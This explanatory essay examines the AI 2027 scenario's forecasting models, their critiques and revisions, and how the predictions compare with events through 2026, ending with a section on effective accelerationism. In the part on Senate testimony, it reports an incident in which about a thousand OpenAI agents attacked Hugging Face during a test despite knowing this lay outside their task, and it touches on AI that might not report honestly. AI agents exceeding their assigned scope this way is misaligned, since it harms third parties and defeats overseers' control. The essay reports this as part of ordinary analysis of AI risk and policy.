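In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made the first estimate with forecasters from the company FutureSearch. To meet their standard, an AI company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must complete coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents do not have to choose which experiments to run.

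The forecasters used two methods, the simpler of which extends METR's trend in AI time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to criticism that the team relied too much on straight lines by calling a straight line a great place to start. The forecasters extended the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. To find the arrival date, they needed to know how long the horizon had to be and how fast it would grow.

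They disagreed widely about the required length, which they measured in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked part-time at METR, thought a month and a half of human work would be enough, with an 80% range from 16 hours to two years. Lifland's median was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI that could reliably do six months of real work would probably qualify, but he raised the requirement on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people who set the human times weren't the world's best programmers.

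They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and a faster recent one of 3.5 months, which rested on few data points. They then guessed whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

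AI 2027 forecast that each doubling would take less time than the last, which it called "superexponential" growth, mainly because people seem to need less extra skill to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can manage a month-long project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course.

A computer then drew random values from all these ranges, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times. The simulation added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their public ones. In the simulation, research also sped up as AI became more helpful.

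### Why the horizon becomes infinite

The assumption of 10% shorter doublings has a surprising consequence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. The first *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a horizon of any starting length becomes infinite after 45 months, which is December 2028 when counted from March 2025. If the doubling time is instead 2.5 or 9 months, the ends of the published range, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 or 90 months.

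The table shows how long an AI would take to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon from three starting points. It leaves out any speedup from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |

If the doubling time is constant, an AI whose time horizon starts out 60,000 times shorter needs six more years to catch up, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, it needs less than seven more months. An AI with a horizon of 15 milliseconds can do practically nothing, yet on this second curve it would be ready for ten-year projects before the end of 2028.

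The table also shows that shrinking doubling times alone can't explain how early the forecast was. With Lifland's estimates, a 15-minute starting point and the adjustments for cost and unreleased models, they would put the superhuman coder in about July 2028, compared with about July 2031 at the constant rate. The median of his simulations was August 2027, so the model must have relied heavily on AI speeding up research well before the superhuman coder arrived.

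### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR built. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people given eight hours per problem. A curve fitted to past scores gave a date of 2026. They then listed the ways real work is harder than the benchmark and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

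| Gap to close after the benchmark | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or scores to guide the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed and number of copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
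| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The true totals differ slightly because medians don't add exactly, and the simulation also shortened the totals to account for AI's help with research.

Much of the disagreement is about work without clear feedback. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, and agents did so about ten times as often as human experts. But an engineer at a company may have only a vague description of what her colleagues want. Lifland thought an AI that could finish month-long projects would already have learned most of what it needed for such work. The FutureSearch forecasters were less sure, and stressed how hard it is to balance the changing wishes of dozens of people.

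*Comments on AI 2027* contains the more general objection to the method that people have often listed everything they thought separated a benchmark from real ability, only to discover more gaps after AI had closed the ones on the list. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, with the concession that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The forecasters allow for this problem in the row for overlooked gaps, with estimates from 3 months to nearly 15 months.

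These were the medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder in April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | no forecast | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

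The last column allows for events outside the models. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* explains that FutureSearch made its date about a year later because governments might intervene and leading companies might suffer setbacks or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast, after checking its mathematics and running its code. The critique did not cover the rest of *AI 2027*.

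One of titotal's main targets was the superexponential curve. An argument that long tasks get easier might justify some kind of faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. The doubling time could instead fall from seven months to three and stay there, and the horizon would then grow very fast but never become infinite. titotal argued that the forecasters had chosen a curve that must reach infinity by a fixed date and had given little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

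Because of that choice, the superexponential forecast would hardly change even if METR's measurements of the starting horizon were wildly wrong. In those simulations, the assumed shape of the curve matters far more than what AI could do in 2025.

titotal also found that the write-up didn't always match the code. It presents the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores as a step in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, but the simulation never used that curve. It drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Readers who saw the fitted curve could easily think that the result owed more to data and less to judgement than it did.

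Another mismatch, a bug in the code, made the model's median forecast about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic explained in a note added in December 2025 that the bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. The researchers meant the speed-up to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06.

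The team publicised its forecast with a graph that showed METR's data and a curve rising towards the superhuman coder, but titotal found that this wasn't the curve in the timelines model. The scenario has its own curve, which the AI Futures Project described as starting at a horizon of 30 minutes, with a first doubling of four months and each doubling 15% easier than the last. If "easier" means quicker, the horizon becomes infinite after about 27 months instead of 45. It passes one year of work, roughly the level the scenario requires, after 23 months. Counting from April 2025, that is March 2027, the month in which Agent-3 arrives. It is reasonable to illustrate a story with the curve it follows, but a reader could easily mistake that curve for the central result of the simulations.

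Finally, titotal drew several curves through METR's data and showed that they fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. For example, if the horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of seven months implies a horizon of about 0.7 seconds six years earlier, and the superexponential curve implies about 1.7 seconds. Those values would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements. By December 2028, however, the constant rate gives about 22 hours, while the superexponential curve has reached infinity.

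titotal had no objection to people making rough models for their own use. The complaint was that others were treating this one as rigorous research and making decisions about their lives on the strength of it.

### The replies

Lifland answered on LessWrong, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. He agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them, and awarded a $500 bounty. But he said that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility and that the critique had not changed their overall medians much. He also challenged critics to produce a better forecast.

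He had already revised the model in May, after feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the change in the time-horizon method, 13 months, came from better accounting for diminishing returns in software research.

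The May version also partly fixed the problem of the starting horizon. Lifland argued that nobody should apply the superexponential curve to an AI with a tiny horizon, because the reasons for expecting faster growth are stronger for long tasks. He replaced the fixed probability with one that starts lower and rises as the horizon grows. This sensible change removes the most absurd results, but it also implies that the model had stayed realistic because of judgement about when to apply the curve, not because of the curve itself.

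The forecasters qualified the formula's infinite horizon in a footnote. They pointed out that METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats people. If success keeps getting rarer as tasks get longer, the horizon will stay finite even for an AI far better than any person, though it might become so long that the difference hardly matters.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, praised the critique's thoroughness but defended the idea of superexponential growth. He argued that an AI that can plan a year-long project, check its own work and recover from its errors may need few new skills for a two-year project. He also rejected the advice against acting on such models, because people who ignore this forecast still have to choose careers and policies, and will rely on some other view of the future that is probably vaguer and harder to check. Other defenders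 on LessWrong made much the same point.

That is a good reason to publish a rough forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. titotal's objections seriously weaken the time-horizon method as evidence for any particular year. They weaken the claim that 2027 was possible less, since the forecasters' ranges were wide and a steady trend with some help from AI could also produce an early date. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence. The FutureSearch results support that description, since its forecasters used the same general framework with different judgements and got a date four or five years later.

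The team replaced both methods with a single model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it predicted that AI would help less with AI research before then.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and asked how quickly better software alone, with no increase in the computing power used for training, would then lead to superintelligence.

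AI 2027 defined two milestones in between. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, and is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher, measured in doublings of skill, is twice the best human's lead over a typical researcher at a leading company.

| Milestone | Date in the story (race ending) | Median forecast | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
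|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | about 3.5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The last two columns show how more than a century of research fits into less than a year. During the first 3.5 years of work, the speed-up rises smoothly from 5 to 25 as the gap closes, so the time needed is (3.5 ÷ 5) × (1 − 5/25) ÷ ln(25/5), or about 0.35 years (four months). At a constant speed-up of 5, the same work would take about eight months. By the same formula, the next 19 years of work take less than four months and the final 95 take about two.

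Those three periods add up to just under ten months, which is close to the pace of the story. The median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, a few months later than that total implies, because some simulations stall for a very long time. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. So even assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would take more than seventy years.

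The speed-ups therefore matter a great deal, and the evidence for them is thin. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They then guessed how much plentiful coding would help in other ways. A company could give all its computing power to the most urgent project, which might speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments and fewer wasted ones might each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2. They also allowed for the risk that identical copies of the AI would share blind spots. Together these guesses gave a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5.

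When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended that method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417. They thought this was too high and turned to surveys. In a small poll, AI safety researchers had estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from this that people working thirty times faster, but with no more chips, would make progress about seven times as fast. Adjusting for more workers, better workers and less variety among them raised the figure to 26. Another calculation, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24, so they chose 25.

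The calculations that gave 24 and 26 are only a partial check on each other, because both use the same estimate of how much better a company would do if all its staff were as good as its best. That estimate came from eight friends of the forecasters, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that such a company would do 6.25 times better than one with typical researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced its effect to 2.5.

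The estimate of 19 years for the next gap is just as sensitive to its assumptions. The forecasters assumed that the field would have accumulated ten years of research by the time AI matched a typical researcher at a leading company, and that people would need five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. Total research would then have grown by half, from 10 to 15 years. The next gap is twice as large, so research must grow by half two more times, from 15 to 22.5 and then to 33.75 years, which takes about 19 years. If the earlier gap had needed ten years instead of five, research would have had to double two more times, from 20 to 80 years, and the estimate would have been 60 years.

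The 19-year figure assumes strong returns to research, with each doubling of total effort making AI's research labour about four doublings more valuable. The 4 works much like *r* in the previous section, where a value above 1 meant accelerating progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that 4 was at the high end of Davidson's estimates, and said they gave more weight to jumps in the quality of AI's thinking. FutureSearch again forecast slower progress, with a median of about a year for this step, compared with about four months for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

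### Did the authors expect it in 2027?

For most of AI 2027's authors, 2027 was the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive, not the median, though the title made many readers think otherwise. The AI Futures Project stated in the scenario that its authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2030, while their most likely years were 2027 or 2028. Lifland's median was 2030. Jurkovic, who helped with the forecast but didn't write the scenario, had a median of 2028.

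The medians are later than the most likely year because the team was writing in 2025, so a superhuman coder could hardly arrive more than two years before 2027 but could easily arrive twenty years after. In Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps simulation, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was December 2028. His May revision made 2027 and 2028 about equally likely and moved the median to March 2030.

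These dates are also for the superhuman coder, not superintelligence. Someone whose median for the coder was 2030, and who expected takeoff to last about a year, would have expected superintelligence in 2031 at the earliest. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 because every event happens close to its most likely time or a little sooner.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues disclosed this in a footnote, where they wrote that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the story's and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". But AI 2027 has the year in its title, and its introduction called the scenario a "best guess" about what the future might look like. Few readers would gather from this that the team thought AGI would probably arrive later. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note near the top of the page to prevent misunderstandings.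 In it, the team explained that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

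## How has AI 2027 compared with events since April 2025?

So far AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. These estimates cover only the opening of the scenario, which mostly continues existing trends. The intelligence explosion comes in 2027, and matching events before then is weak evidence that it will happen.

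Progress can be slower than in AI 2027 without making the authors' own forecasts too early. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would arrive after about 31 months, around November 2027, still earlier than the authors' medians of 2028 to 2030. Lifland's median of 2030 requires a pace of only about 37%. The story ran ahead of the forecasts partly for a practical reason. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median had moved later while they were writing, and that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

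### How the authors measure pace

For each prediction with a number attached, the team estimates how fast reality has moved compared with the story. A score of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is an easy example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months later. In the story, the leading company gets there in June 2025, after about two months, so the valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted speed. (Lifland later gave the team's score as 44%, so their exact calculation must differ a little.)

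The overall score depends heavily on how the scores for individual predictions are combined. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 such predictions, seven of them about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The average of all 15 scores is 75% and the median is 84%. The team preferred to group the predictions by subject and combine the groups, which gave 58% to 66%. They argued that computing power deserved less weight because they were less uncertain about how many chips companies would have than about what AI the chips would produce. That seems reasonable, and it lowered their own scenario's overall score.

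Coding benchmarks also lowered the average. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that hadn't already seen the answers might have struggled to score above 84%.

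The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was already helping. When the team wrote the story, METR had not yet published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. By the end of 2025, the speed-up had only reached about the level the team had assumed at the start, though in its view the growth had been roughly as fast as expected.

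The August figure of 70% to 90% isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the team dropped predictions whose dates had long passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and stopped grading the largest Chinese company's computing budget, for which they had too little data. These changes may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but some of it is real.

### Hits and misses

The authors reasonably count the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", as a success. They were less happy with its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up".

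| Prediction in AI 2027 | What had happened by August 2026, unless another date is given |
|---|---|
| AI does much of the coding at leading companies by early 2026 | Close. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in February, nine months after its release. |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Close. Epoch's index suggested four months, but the authors suspected that the true gap was wider. |
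| The Chinese government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it. |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Missed. The authors judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against AI agents. |
| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Missed. In February the authors put the lead at zero to two months. |
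| AI becomes a much more prominent issue for the public | Missed. The survey they had chosen showed no movement, which they called their biggest error. |

They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters commit to a measure in advance so that they can't fall back on impressions later.

Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic had passed that level by the end of July, though it relied on a single source. Revenue is some evidence of progress because customers' payments are hard to fake and don't depend on the forecasters' judgement. However, it doesn't measure how much AI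 helps with research, which the plot of AI 2027 depends on.

AI 2027 predicts that AI will make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implies that AI had made progress there about 1.6 times as fast, with wide uncertainty. If that's right, the company had about two-thirds of the predicted gain. The prediction soon becomes much harder to match, because in the scenario an AI called Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027.

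### The measurement that ran out

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) still treats METR's time-horizon trend as the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. By that measure, AI 2027 did well or badly depending on which of its curves one uses. In February the 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The team had publicised the scenario with a different graph, which contained an error, and the horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as in that graph.

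METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a 50% horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled more than twice in about seven months, faster than the 4.5 months per doubling that AI 2027's forecasters had assumed.

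After that, the measurements aren't much use, because METR can only find a model's horizon if it has enough tasks that the model can't do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That limit is too low to test AI 2027's forecasts for the end of 2026. The typical AI 2027 simulation has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. A curve that the AI 2027 team drew later, for its newer forecasting model, puts the 80% horizon at about a year.

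### The forecasts move later, then sooner

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept revising their own forecasts while grading the story. Since the end of 2025 they have used the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how computing power, research staff and AI's own contributions combine to produce better AI. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

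| Date of forecast | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | no forecast | no forecast | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | no forecast | no forecast | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

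All of these forecasts are medians. In 2025 Lifland moved his forecast later after correcting the old timelines model and reading METR's trial of coding tools, and again after seeing early results from the new model. Kokotajlo thought events were lagging somewhat behind the scenario.

Around the turn of the year, several newspapers presented the new model as a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that some reporters had implied they were once confident of 2027. Reporters had also compared the most likely year from the earlier forecast with the median from a later one, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings. The team wrote to each publication, and the only one that answered denied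 making any mistake.

The corrections are fair, though the authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. According to the AI Futures Project's own record, Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved later by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

Kokotajlo's estimate of the time left until AGI hardly changed in three years. In December 2022 he expected AGI in 2027, a little under five years away, and in January 2026 he expected it at the end of 2030, again nearly five years away.

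Then in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. After adding new models to their data, they thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months, so perhaps a third of his revision came from his impression of one model.

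Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates. Most of those who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same evidence, or they may have been influenced by reading one another. FutureSearch's author also admitted to having a feeling about which way the next revision would go, which a good forecaster shouldn't have.

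In August the team again moved its dates slightly earlier. They now estimated when the automated coder would arrive in three ways: from time horizons, from the revenue of the leading AI company, and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The model had also left out the time needed to retrain an AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

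The meaning of the forecasts also changed in August. Before then, the forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had assumed that nobody would. They now forecast only what happens if work goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to refute. If a government restricts AI research and there is no automated coder by the end of 2030, the forecast may still have been correct, and people will have to argue about how much the restrictions mattered.

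### A forecast on the back of an envelope

The authors gave most weight to coding uplift, and they published a version simple enough to work by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one. If it doubles every *D* months, the wait for an automated coder is

*D* × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's medians were 2x for the uplift today, 20x for the uplift required and five months for *D*. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the automated coder's arrival around May 2028. If each doubling takes ten months instead, it arrives in early 2030.

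The table changes one of his three numbers at a time.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | early 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift required of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

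The uplift required barely affects the result, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons, but nobody has measured the other two numbers well. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 is probably too high.

Kokotajlo based his doubling time on the same kind of evidence. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is a doubling every two months. He and his colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend. He then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who both felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

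The formula also assumes that uplift can reach 20x without hitting a limit. If AI made 90% of an engineer's work instantaneous but couldn't help with the other 10%, uplift would stall at 10x and the automated coder would never arrive. The authors assume that AI will eventually be able to do all of the work. One of them, Brendan Halstead, raised the possibility that the remaining difficulty will be getting AI to report honestly and do what people want, in which case better technical skills would add little more.

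Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date, and took this as some reason for confidence. It is only a small reason, because he chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. The authors conceded that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their numbers. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift results before choosing his.

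### Can the authors grade themselves?

They have a reputation at stake, they chose which predictions to count, and some of the values they compare with the story are their own guesses. A reader of the February grading noticed that they had put the leading company zero to two months ahead without naming it, which makes the lead hard to check.

To its credit, the team published all its predictions and scores in a spreadsheet and chose the less flattering average. It also recorded misses that few readers would have remembered. Much of the evidence, such as revenue figures and METR's measurements, comes from outside the team.

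Few outsiders have graded AI 2027's predictions. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a LessWrong-style review from mid-July 2025, concluded that AI agents were already late, but only about 13% of the time until the scenario's self-improving AI had passed by then. FutureSearch has also written about the scenario, but its forecasters helped make the original timelines forecast.

Even a neutral grader would struggle to tell from 2025 and 2026 whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because someone who expects coding agents to keep improving and then stall would have predicted much the same for those years as someone who expects the explosion. The AI Futures Project had published no further grading or forecast by 24 November 2026, so 2027, the scenario's most distinctive year, will begin without a newer one unless the project publishes it in December.

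### From a forecast to a plan

People in government have read the scenario. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a web article with no named author, repeats a report that Vice President JD Vance was one of them, but the article is weak evidence of what he thought of the scenario.

Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 is better documented. In the text of his talk, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI will do the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He didn't name AI 2027, but he described much the same danger, in which companies put AI in charge of making its successors and people can no longer follow what is happening. He could now point to a real case from that July, when a group of about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although they knew this was outside their task.

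He asked for far more openness, since METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several such incidents and had six days on site to do it. He also asked for a shift of computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for such research, and suggested that cutting that share to 10% would slow the race considerably.

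Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, testified at the same hearing. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he thanked the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and its senior Democrat, Andy Kim, for taking rogue AI seriously. Five days later Kokotajlo repeated his call for transparency and a slower pace to the New York City Council, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Politicians were clearly paying attention by then, though the summer's incidents probably had more to do with that than AI 2027 did.

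In July 2026 the team also published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a course of action, whereas AI 2027 only made predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of *Plan A*, describes it at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *Plan A* assumes that the American government makes only good decisions and that every other country acts according to its interests.

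The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China. Neither trusts the other, so they jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. A country that secretly trained AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so everyone else would have that long to act.

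In the early 2030s both countries let AI improve at an agreed rate, and in the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set billions of copies to work on the alignment problem. They give the AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons only around 2040, once people are very sure that it is aligned. Superintelligence comes after that. Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI advises doing so to be certain, and he adds in passing that they will probably have conquered ageing by then.

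The slowdown is slow only compared with AI 2027. Alexander expects the economy to more than double in some years of the 2030s and imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. He presents this to accelerationists, including Marc Andreessen, as a faster future than the one they are asking for.

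## What do effective accelerationists believe, and do they expect a fast takeoff?

Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly, but they don't necessarily expect a fast takeoff. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, doubts there will be one. He bases his confidence that AI will turn out well on thermodynamics and free markets, and very little on Good's feedback loop.

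### The argument in the founding notes

Verdon and bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a list of points that they described as "quickly put together". Put in order, their argument goes like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into more entropy, which is roughly heat and disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
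2. Life arose from this tendency, because living things seek out energy and reproduce. Intelligence helps them to spot patterns that lead to more resources.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. A population adapts faster the more its members differ, according to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher.
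5. Governments that control technology from the top reduce those differences, and they can't understand such a complicated system well enough to steer it.
6. People should therefore leave the system free to adapt, and help it to speed up.

The argument's advice is based on claims about how the world works. Someone could accept all the claims and still reject the advice, and several of the claims are doubtful.

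### What England's physics shows

Verdon and bayeslord derive dissipative adaptation from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name, which runs together several related results. The most relevant one, by Gavin Crooks, compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces an amount of entropy Δ*S*, then

probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(Δ*S*/*k*),

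where *k* is a constant of nature. A falling glass produces a lot of entropy when it shatters, so it is vastly more likely to shatter than the pieces are to fly back together. But the formula doesn't make the glass more likely to fall than to stay on the shelf.

Verdon seems to need that stronger claim. In late 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arrangements of matter are exponentially more likely if they are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). That claim compares different possible futures, while Crooks's formula compares a future only with its own reversal.

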